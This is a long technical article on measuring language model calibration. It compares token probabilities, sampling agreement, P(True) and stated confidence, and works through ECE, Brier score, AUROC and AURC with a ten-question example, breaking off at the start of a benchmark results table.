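# Token probabilities, sampling agreement and stated confidence as measures of language model calibration

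## What it means to read a model's confidence, and why tuned models raise the question

Chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that continue text. Their answers are sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Anyone deciding whether to act on an answer would therefore like a number for how likely it is to be correct. Researchers can get such a number from a model in several ways, called confidence channels, which often give different numbers for the same answer.

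The usual test of these numbers is calibration, which measures how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. Perfect calibration means Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. If 70 of 100 answers given with 70% confidence are right, the confidence is calibrated on those questions. If only 50 are right, it is 20 points too high. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong.

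### From next-token probabilities to an answer

Text goes into a model and comes out of it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary V. Given the text so far, x, the model computes a score for every token y in the vocabulary. This score is the logit, L(y; x). A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, in the notation of Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*:

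P(y | x) = exp(L(y; x)) / Σ exp(L(z; x)), with the sum over all tokens z in V.

The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Before the softmax, the software divides every logit by a setting called temperature, T. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a higher T makes them more even, and a lower T concentrates them on the most probable tokens.

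The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place.

### Four channels applied to one sum

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) illustrate three of the channels by asking OpenAI's GPT-3 model a single question, "What is 952 − 55?" The model answers 897. The same question can also illustrate the fourth channel. The confidence figures that follow are invented.

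Token probability comes from the formula above. Suppose the vocabulary splits 897 into "8" and "97", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. The product is 0.72. Because a product shrinks as answers get longer, many researchers take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens (here T is a length, not a temperature). The square root of 0.72 is about 0.85, so even in the simplest channel, choosing whether to take the root changes the result by 13 percentage points in this example.

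To measure confidence by sampling agreement, one asks the model the question ten times with random sampling. If it answers 897 seven times, 907 twice and 887 once, its confidence in 897 is 0.7.

P(True) requires a second query. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues give the model the question and the proposed answer, ask whether that answer is true or false, and use the probability of the "true" option as the measure. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the normalized form P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)), which ignores probability assigned to other tokens. If "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" has 0.20, the normalized value is 0.75.

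Verbalized confidence is the simplest to obtain. The user asks for the probability that the answer is correct and takes the number the model writes, say 0.95. A word such as "medium" also works if someone has assigned it a number.

One answer now has confidences of 0.72 (or 0.85), 0.70, 0.75 and 0.95. Nothing in the machinery forces them to agree. The channels also make different demands on whoever wants to use them:

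| Channel | Access it needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Almost none: the model computes them anyway |
| Sampling agreement | Text only | Several more full answers, and a way to match those that agree |
| P(True) | Probabilities of "True" and "False" | One short second query |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | A few more tokens, or one short second query |

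Sampling takes the most computation. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, drew ten samples per question, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew fifty. The computation increases further when every sample contains a written chain of reasoning, as *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) notes. Sampling can also be used when token probabilities are unavailable. Tian and colleagues worked with closed models that didn't return them, so they estimated P(True) by asking the true-or-false question repeatedly and counting the "true" answers.

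That kind of substitution still matters because several recent commercial models withhold token probabilities. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the GPT-5 series error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models." In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them from both models with reasoning switched off. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's forum, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. These are individual users' reports, and the policies may change. Much of the evidence on token probabilities comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with full access to those probabilities.

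### Why neither number is a confidence in correctness by definition

A token probability is the probability of a text, not of the claim the text makes. Lin and colleagues note that someone who thinks a vaccine will probably work is expressing confidence about the vaccine, not about the string "vaccine". In an example from Nakkiran and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These answers mean the same thing and divide the probability among them, so each can score low even if the model almost never names another city. One could add up the probabilities of the paraphrases for a short answer, but a complicated claim has far too many, and it is unclear which texts count as paraphrases.

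Researchers often avoid the problem of paraphrase by using multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter. Kadavath and colleagues consider it crucial that the model is given the lettered options before it answers, since otherwise probability is split between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Sampling agreement handles paraphrase by grouping answers that mean the same before counting them. But the share of samples still measures how often the model produces an answer, and a model can repeat a mistake every time if the mistake is common in the training text.

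A stated percentage has the opposite problem. Its wording refers to correctness, but it is generated text. The "95" in "95%" comes from the same softmax as any other token, with "90" and "80" as alternatives, and ordinary training on text doesn't check such numbers against the model's accuracy. Lin and colleagues added such a step by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 10,000 examples in which the confidence label was the model's measured accuracy on that type of sum. They also concede that a model could become well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person.

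Pretraining gives us a reason to expect token probabilities to track the truth. In this first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose that on some group of questions a model puts 70% on its favourite answer, and that answer is right 60% of the time. If all other answers count as one alternative, the average penalty is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would cut it to 0.673. Training therefore tends to reduce miscalibration, because doing so is an easy way to lower the penalty.

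Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple formalized this intuition by proving that a model is perfectly calibrated over groups of answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that real pretraining finds these gains, and support the assumption with partial proofs and a large set of experiments. The argument also requires the model to have some estimate of the spread of its answers before it produces the first token, which is plausible for questions about capitals and less so for long calculations. It covers only models trained with this penalty, and the chat models that most people use have since gone through further training of a different kind.

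### Preference tuning and the first reports

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text but makes an awkward assistant, so developers tune it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard steps. First, the model trains on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Next, developers fit a reward model, which scores answers according to people's preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. This sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The term "preference tuning" covers both RLHF and DPO.

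The new objective no longer rewards probabilities that match actual frequencies. If one answer earns the highest reward, a model maximises its reward by giving that answer every time, even where the base model had reasonably split its probability 60 to 40. Tian and colleagues describe the effect as a shift of probability onto the preferred answers. Xiao and colleagues call a closely related effect preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, the tuned model favours it by more than 70%. They argue that the effect extends to exam questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

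Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral-7B, a small model, with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning and one that also had DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated and the other two were better, which suggests that DPO does the damage. The comparison covers only one model family, but it fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining penalty and DPO abandons it.

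The observation is older than these explanations. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 charted the model's calibration before and after tuning. Both plots used the same subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and compared the probability the model gave an answer letter with how often that letter was correct. Before tuning, the points lay almost on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. After tuning, they lay well away from it, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy had risen from 0.007 to 0.074. OpenAI did not describe how the individual probabilities had shifted.

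Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had seen the same problem the year before and tried to fix it. Almost all of their work concerned base models, but "as a quick experiment" they also plotted the calibration of a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its calibration looked very poor. Raising the temperature of its probabilities to a single value, T = 2.5, largely fixed the calibration on three different evaluations.

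On a question with two options, a confidence of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. A temperature of 2.5 raises the odds to the power 1/2.5, which gives about 6.3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.86. In the same way, 0.90 becomes 0.71. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) establishes that a higher temperature always increases uncertainty and never changes the top answer. Kadavath and colleagues had tested one kind of tuned model, and they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

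The models in both reports are long out of date, but the basic observation has held up. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and tuned versions of six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. The chat template, the markers that frame a text as a conversation, widened it by another 2.7 points. In that normal chat format, even the best-calibrated tuned model had a larger gap (0.109) than the worst-calibrated base model (0.103). The comparison treats all training after pretraining as one package, so it cannot show how much of the wider gap comes from preference tuning.

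Developers have mostly stopped reporting calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none covered it.

### Lost information or a distorted scale

Kadavath's temperature adjustment suggests that the tuned model's probabilities were still informative, just too extreme. A single temperature adds no information about any particular question, so it could only have worked if the differences between the model's strong and weak answers had survived tuning in compressed form.

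Plaut and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a hypothetical model that gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8. These probabilities are poor estimates of how often the answers are right, yet a cut-off at 0.85 would separate right from wrong perfectly. They then looked for this pattern in 14 chat models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The probabilities were consistently too high, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated. But among the ten most accurate models, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones in 99 of 100 tests. With GPT-4 Turbo, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With Falcon 7B, the weakest model, the figure was 52%, so its probabilities were little help in telling correct answers from wrong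 ones. Plaut and colleagues conclude that tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) repeated the GPT-4 analysis on base, tuned and reasoning models from five providers. Many of the tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question. Müller and colleagues judge that such near-constant scores are no longer useful for judging any single answer.

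The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Müller and colleagues measured calibration and deliberately did not judge the models by how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 look identical on a chart, and ten samples would almost never reveal the difference, but a temperature of 2.5 spreads them to 0.94 and 0.98 on a two-option question. Only testing can show whether differences that small still separate right answers from wrong ones, and the result may well vary from model to model.

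Retraining cannot settle it either. Xiao and colleagues reduced the calibration error of several preference-tuned models from 14–20% to 2–7% by training them further on questions with known answers. But such training can add new information as well as uncover what was already there.

If tuning has only stretched the scale of a model's token probabilities, a user who can see them and has a few labelled questions can correct for it. Plaut and colleagues needed just 20 such questions to choose a useful cut-off. If tuning has removed the information from the probabilities, rescaling can't restore it, and the user has to turn to another measure of confidence. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the percentages tuned models state are often better calibrated than their probabilities as estimated by sampling.

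## What the metrics measure, and how they can reverse a verdict

Calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones are different properties, and different metrics measure them. The choice of metric can therefore determine whether token probabilities, sampling agreement or stated confidence looks best.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. Channel A gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. Channel B gives the seven right answers 0.95 and the three wrong ones 0.85. A's average confidence matches the model's accuracy, but its scores can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones because they are all the same. B's average confidence is 22 points too high, but a cut-off at 0.90 separates all three wrong answers from the right ones.

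| Metric | Channel A | Channel B | B after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal bins (lower is better) | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| ECE, five equal bins (lower is better) | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.2185 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Share of questions answered without error | 0% | 70% | 70% |

A has the better ECE and Brier score, and B is better on every other metric. Such reversals also happen with real models. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), token probabilities read after a bare question had the better average ECE, while stated confidence had the better average AUROC.

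### Calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is by far the most common measure of calibration, according to *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. Each bin has a gap between its share of right answers and its mean confidence, and ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, with the sum over all bins b.

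All of A's answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. B's answers fall into two bins. The seven answers at 0.95 are all right, a gap of 0.05, and the three at 0.85 are all wrong, a gap of 0.85. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives B an ECE of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29.

Other formulas combine the same gaps differently. The root-mean-square version in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* gives B an error of 0.47, and a version that keeps only the largest gap gives 0.85. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counted 82 major metrics for classifiers and object detectors. Two papers' "calibration errors" are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Lane describes a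 signed version, accuracy minus confidence, which is −0.22 for B, and the negative sign indicates overconfidence.

### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the grade y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for A and 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.85² = 0.2185 for B.

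Squaring the error ensures that only the true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer's true probability of being right is q and the channel reports c, the expected score is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (c − q)². The first term does not depend on c, and the second is smallest when c = q. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

The Brier score splits into three parts. Put all answers with the same confidence into a group g, let a_g be the accuracy of that group, and let a be the overall accuracy. Then Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

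- reliability = Σ (n_g / N) × (c_g − a_g)², the squared calibration error;
- resolution = Σ (n_g / N) × (a_g − a)², which is large when the groups differ in accuracy;
- uncertainty = a(1 − a), which depends only on how many answers are right.

Uncertainty is 0.21 for both channels. A's reliability and resolution are both 0. B has a reliability of 0.2185, which is poor (lower is better, despite the name), and a resolution of 0.21, the maximum possible for these answers. The two Brier scores are nearly equal, but A is penalized because it contains no information about individual answers, and B because its information is on the wrong scale.

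The totals are so close that the choice of penalty determines which comes out ahead. Log loss, the negative logarithm that is also the pretraining penalty, is strictly proper too. On the ten grades, it is 0.611 for A and 0.605 for B, which puts B slightly ahead. But Lane points out that log loss becomes infinite if a channel gives zero probability to what turns out to be true, so a single wrong label can dominate the average.

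The three-way split helps only when several answers share a confidence value. If every answer has its own value, each group holds one answer and has an accuracy of 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, and the whole Brier score counts as reliability. This is a minor problem for stated percentages, which tend to repeat. Token probabilities hardly ever repeat, so they must be binned first, and the three parts then add up only approximately to the Brier score.

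### Ranking and selective prediction

AUROC compares pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer:

AUROC = Pr(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × Pr(c_right = c_wrong)

The ten questions yield 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. With B, the right answer has the higher confidence in all 21, so the AUROC is 1. With A, all 21 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.5. Ties are common among stated numbers because models often give the same few round values.

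Selective prediction uses the ranking directly. The system answers only when confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold traces the risk-coverage curve. For B, risk stays at 0 up to 70% coverage, then rises to 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10 as the three wrong answers are included. For A, the curve is a single point, because any threshold admits either all ten answers or none.

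The area under this curve, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage. Kim and Kang compute it by keeping the k most confident answers for each k from 1 to N and averaging the N error rates, with ties in random order. This gives 0.30 for A and 0.065 for B. Even a perfect ranking can't reach 0 here, because full coverage includes the wrong answers. AURC therefore depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so it compares channels fairly only when they score the same answers. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, also reports how far AURC exceeds the lowest value possible at the observed accuracy. This excess is about 0.235 for A and 0 for B.

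### Constant scores

A researcher can produce a channel like A on purpose. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, did so with a widely used image classifier. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as the confidence for each of 40,000 others. The classifier's choices didn't change, so its accuracy stayed at 85%, but its ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002. By ECE and accuracy alone, the constant beat every serious method in the comparison, including temperature scaling, a standard correction that only reached an ECE of 0.026.

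The trick did show up in the Brier score over all 1,000 image classes, which worsened from 0.227 to 0.275 with the constant. Temperature scaling improved it to 0.220. Chidambaram and Ge conclude that studies should always report a proper score alongside the calibration error. They list influential papers that reported mostly or only ECE and accuracy, including two early studies of language models.

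Their remedy is sound but incomplete. In the ten-question example, the constant channel also has a slightly better Brier score, because B's scale is so far off. A constant set to the model's accuracy, a, always has a Brier score of a(1 − a), and an informative channel with a bad enough scale will do worse. AUROC does distinguish the two, because a constant always has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance.

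### Bins and sample size

B's ECE drops from 0.29 to 0.22 when the ten bins become five. All ten answers then fall in the bin from 0.8 to 1.0, where the mean confidence is 0.92 and the accuracy is 0.70. Confidence was slightly too low on the right answers and much too high on the wrong ones, and these errors partly cancel within one bin. Merging bins often lowers ECE and can never raise it.

Bins can also hold equal numbers of answers instead of covering equal ranges. Two such bins of five give B an ECE of 0.27. According to Lane, equal-count bins have less bias, but they must split tied scores between bins. If software splits A's ten identical scores into two bins of five by their order in the file, the ECE is 0.10 or 0.30, depending on where the wrong answers are in the file. Studies of language models have no standard binning method. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, Grimbly uses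 fifteen with equal counts, and *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses twenty of equal width.

A tiny change in the scores can also cause a large jump in ECE. Suppose channel A gave the seven right answers 0.7001 and the three wrong ones 0.6999. With ten bins, the two groups now fall into different bins, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.42. With five bins, it stays at practically 0. Comparing each exact score with its accuracy, without bins, also gives 0.42, so the fault lies in the definition of ECE as well as in the binning. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) cites a proof that the jump can come arbitrarily close to 0.5, however small the change in the scores.

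Small samples inflate the ECE estimate. If a channel is truly calibrated at 0.70 and is tested on ten new questions, the model will often get six or eight right instead of seven, which gives an ECE of 0.10. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the ECE is 0.11, although the true error is zero. With 1,000 questions, the average falls to about 0.01. But if a calibrated channel's confidences are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin holds only 100 questions and the average rises to about 0.03, so an ECE of 0.03 on such a test is not evidence of miscalibration.

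*V-ECE* (2026) traces this bias to using the same data both to estimate the accuracy in each bin and to measure the distance from it, so that noise counts as error. The paper instead learns a correction on one set of questions and measures how much the correction improves the scores on another. A poor correction makes this estimate too low, so it errs in the opposite direction.

Too few bins hide errors that cancel within a bin, while too many leave too little data in each. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives the number that minimises its bound on the bias. Because the bias shrinks as the sample grows, a model tested on 200 questions tends to have a higher ECE than an equally calibrated one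 tested on 10,000.

### Smooth and kernel estimators

Kernel estimators do away with bins. To estimate the accuracy at a confidence t, they average the grades of all the answers, giving more weight to those whose confidence lies near t:

accuracy(t) = Σ K(t, c_i) × y_i / Σ K(t, c_i)

K is usually a bell-shaped curve, and its width, called the bandwidth, determines how near a point must be to count. This avoids choosing bins, but someone still has to choose the bandwidth.

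In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) choose the bandwidth from the data. They smooth the errors y − c instead of the grades, and add up the absolute size of the smoothed curve. A wider kernel lets more errors cancel, so this total never rises as the bandwidth grows. The total equals the bandwidth at exactly one value, which they take as the calibration error. This error is 0.22 for B and 0 for A.

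Błasiok and Nakkiran justify the method by how well it tracks the distance from calibration, a quantity from *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022). This distance is the smallest average change to the scores that would make them calibrated. The nudged version of A is at most 0.0001 from calibration, which fits the intuition that the nudge changed nothing important. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that their measure always lies between half this distance and twice its square root, so it can't jump from 0 to 0.42 after such a nudge. For those who prefer bins, *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* recommends adding the bin width to the ECE. B then gets 0.39 with ten bins and 0.42 with five, so the coarser bins no longer look better.

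Smoothing doesn't solve the problem of constant scores. In Chidambaram and Ge's test, the constant score had the same near-zero error under SmoothECE as under ordinary ECE. B's distance from calibration is 0.22, and one way to eliminate it is to move all ten scores to 0.70, which would remove the differences between scores that made B useful.

In practice the estimator may matter less than this theory suggests. Kim and Kang tried three alternatives to ten-bin ECE, and none changed the gap between stated confidence and token probability by more than 0.027 on average. Błasiok and Nakkiran also see a case for bins when a forecaster uses only a few values. Their example is the Finnish weather service, whose rain forecasts came in multiples of 10%, so each value could have its own bin. A model that states only round percentages could be binned the same way.

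### Dependence on accuracy

If a channel always gives a confidence close to 1, its ECE is about the same as the model's error rate. A more accurate model looks better calibrated, even though its confidence is just as uninformative. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports data close to this case for five open-weight models on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. Confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all the labels.

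| Model | Error rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.369 | 0.357 | 0.698 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.204 | 0.182 | 0.809 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.200 | 0.181 | 0.804 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.167 | 0.016 | 0.827 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.857 |

For every model except GLM-4, the ECE is within 0.025 of the error rate. The larger Qwen3 model has a much lower ECE than the smaller one, almost entirely because it is more accurate. These saturated scores still rank the answers fairly well, with an AUROC above 0.8 for three of the four models. ECE and AUROC disagree about which model in the last two rows is better. GLM-4 has less than a sixth of the larger Qwen3's calibration error, but the larger Qwen3 ranks its answers better.

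The choice of questions has a similar effect. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* points out that a channel calibrated on a whole benchmark can be badly miscalibrated on parts of it. If the ten questions were split evenly between history and geography, and the model got all five history questions but only two geography questions right, channel A would have an ECE of 0 on the full set and 0.30 on each subject.

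AUROC doesn't depend directly on the share of right answers, since throwing away right answers at random leaves it unchanged on average. It does depend on which questions are in the set, as Grimbly found with AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions translated into African languages. Across seven models, token probability had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Grimbly then kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English fell to the level in the African languages, and the gap almost vanished. Token probability ranked answers to hard questions poorly in English too. A difference in AUROC between two benchmarks may therefore be due to the questions rather than to the confidence.

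### Errors in the grading of answers

All of these metrics depend on correct grading. Grades for multiple-choice questions are reliable, but free-text answers need a rule or another model to decide whether "The capital of Australia is Canberra" matches the reference "Canberra". If the grader wrongly marks one of the seven right answers as wrong, A's ECE rises from 0 to 0.10 and B's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.875.

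Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what such mistakes do to AUROC. The simpler case is a grader whose mistakes have nothing to do with the confidence scores. Let r be the share of passed answers that are truly right, and w the share of failed answers that are truly wrong. Their formula then reduces to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (r + w − 1)

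In the example, r is 1 and w is 3/4, which gives the 0.875. Random grading errors pull every channel's score towards 0.5 by the same factor. This shrinks the differences between channels, but their order stays the same if there are enough questions and the grader is better than chance.

The order can change if the grader and the channel share a bias, such as a bias against long answers. The probability of a whole answer falls with every extra token, so long answers get low confidence. Many studies have graded with ROUGE-L F1, which measures word overlap with the reference and penalises extra words. The sentence about Canberra scores only 0.29 against the one-word reference, so it would fail if the pass mark were 0.5. Long answers therefore tend to get both low confidence and failing grades, and the low confidence appears to signal an error even when the answer is correct.

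Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence methods using seven graders, four models and four question-answering datasets, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Two dummy methods that used only the length of the answer did about as well as real methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model did the grading. Language-model graders also agreed best with human judgments of 450 answers.

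That makes a strong case against word-overlap grading, but model graders have risks too. If the same model supplies the confidence and the grades, it may repeat its mistakes in both. Santilli and colleagues also suspect that a model grader and a channel based on stated confidence could both respond to writing style, though they didn't test this. They recommend checking any model grader against human judgments first. The choice between two simple rules matters too. When Kim and Kang replaced a lenient string match with an exact one, the ECE gap between two channels moved by as much as 0.181 on average.

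### Raw and rescaled scores

The function 10c − 8.5 turns B's 0.95 into 1 and its 0.85 into 0. B's ECE and Brier score both drop to 0, while its AUROC and AURC stay the same because a strictly increasing function keeps the answers in the same order. No function of the scores can lower A's Brier score. A's scores are all 0.70, so any function gives them all the same value, and 0.70 is already the best constant.

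Rescaling therefore tests whether the information is present. If the Brier score falls far below a(1 − a) after rescaling, the information was there and only the scale was wrong, whereas if it stays near a(1 − a), the channel's scores contained little that rescaling could recover. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) makes the same distinction between confidence estimation, which produces a score, and calibration, which adjusts it to fit the observed accuracy.

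The test needs separate questions for fitting and for measuring. The function above fits B perfectly because it was chosen after seeing the ten grades, and a flexible enough function can fit even pure noise. The result also depends on the family of functions. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number, so it can't move 0.85 below 0.5. The best temperature for B, about 2.3, lowers its Brier score only to 0.17. Platt scaling also shifts the log-odds, so it can bring the score arbitrarily close to 0.

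Temperature can even change how questions rank by confidence when a question has more than two options. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 to the two options on one question, and 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12 to the four options on another. At T = 2 the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.43, which reverses the order of the two questions. So a change in AUROC after temperature scaling isn't necessarily a mistake.

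A comparison is unfair if only one channel has been fitted to labelled questions. Token probabilities with a fitted temperature will often have a better ECE than raw stated percentages simply because of the fitting. Comparing two raw channels shows which numbers to trust without any fitting, while comparing them after rescaling both shows which contains more information about correctness. Both comparisons are useful, and they can favour different channels.

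Grimbly found that a model could answer 7.6% of the African-language questions, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its English error rate. Platt scaling, fitted for each language on separate questions, lowered the ECE but did not change that share. Only a better confidence ranking or a more accurate model would raise it.

### When the number itself matters

ECE is still the right measure when someone will use the number as a probability without adjusting it. Suppose acting on a right answer gains 1, acting on a wrong one loses 4, and doing nothing gains 0. (In practice, abstaining usually has a downside too.) Acting has a positive expected value if c × 1 is greater than (1 − c) × 4, which means c > 0.8. A user who trusts B's raw numbers acts on all ten answers and expects to gain 6, but loses 5, even though B ranks the answers perfectly. A user who trusts A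 acts on none and breaks even. If B's numbers were rescaled, a user who trusted them would gain 7.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* explains the same idea in terms of betting, treating a confidence as a fair price for a contract that pays $1 if the answer is right. Ten contracts at B's prices cost $9.20 and pay back $7, while a buyer at A's prices breaks even.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense go further and call AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, because it ignores the numerical values of the confidence scores. This argument is fair for someone who reads "95%" in a chat window and cannot correct it, but less convincing for a company that can grade a few hundred answers and recalibrate the scores.

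The Brier score suits a third situation, where people will act on the confidence values but nobody knows yet what threshold they will use. Suppose that, when the threshold for acting is t, acting on a wrong answer incurs a loss of t and ignoring a right one incurs a loss of 1 − t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the loss from an answer with confidence c is c²/2 if it is wrong and (1 − c)²/2 if it is right. In both cases, this is half the answer's contribution to the Brier score. By this measure, A and B are almost equally good, though at a particular threshold either could be far better than the other.

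## Benchmark comparisons of stated confidence and token probability

The simplest way to compare stated confidence with token probability is to score both on the same benchmark. A 2023 study by Tian and colleagues took this approach and is the source of the common claim that tuned chat models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their own probabilities. Its results support a narrower claim, because it used samples in place of token probabilities and the advantage of stated confidence shrinks on metrics other than ECE. Later studies that used token probabilities have reached conflicting results.

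### Ten samples in place of token probabilities

Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit common misconceptions. The models wrote short free-text answers. GPT-3.5 judged whether each SciQ and TruthfulQA answer meant the same as the reference answer. GPT-4 judged the TriviaQA answers, because GPT-3.5 had often disagreed with a human grader.

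To measure stated confidence, the researchers prompted for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. They compared this with a score called "label probability". Because the closed models returned no token probabilities, they computed this score by drawing ten answers to each question, merging those that meant the same, and taking the share in the largest group. They did the same for Llama 2, although its token probabilities are available. The main comparison is therefore between stated confidence and sampling agreement.

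With enough samples, this share approaches the model's total probability for an answer across all its wordings, which is arguably a better measure than the probability of any one wording. But ten samples give only a rough estimate, and picking the most common answer biases it upwards. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one has an average share of 0.62 in ten draws. (Doubling the number of samples did not noticeably improve GPT-3.5's calibration.)

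The two Claude models had a further problem because their default setting drew each token only from the most probable candidates that together held 70% of the probability. A token with a probability of 0.7 or more therefore came up every time, so an answer could get a share of 1 even if the model's probability for it was much lower.

### The advantage on ECE and on other metrics

According to the study's abstract, stated confidence often cut ECE by about half. The table shows results for the plainest prompt, though some other wordings did better. Each cell gives the score for the sampled share first, then the score for stated confidence. "Rescaled" scores are those after temperature scaling, which was fitted on a fifth of the questions and tested on the rest.

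| Questions and model | ECE | ECE, rescaled | Brier, rescaled | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
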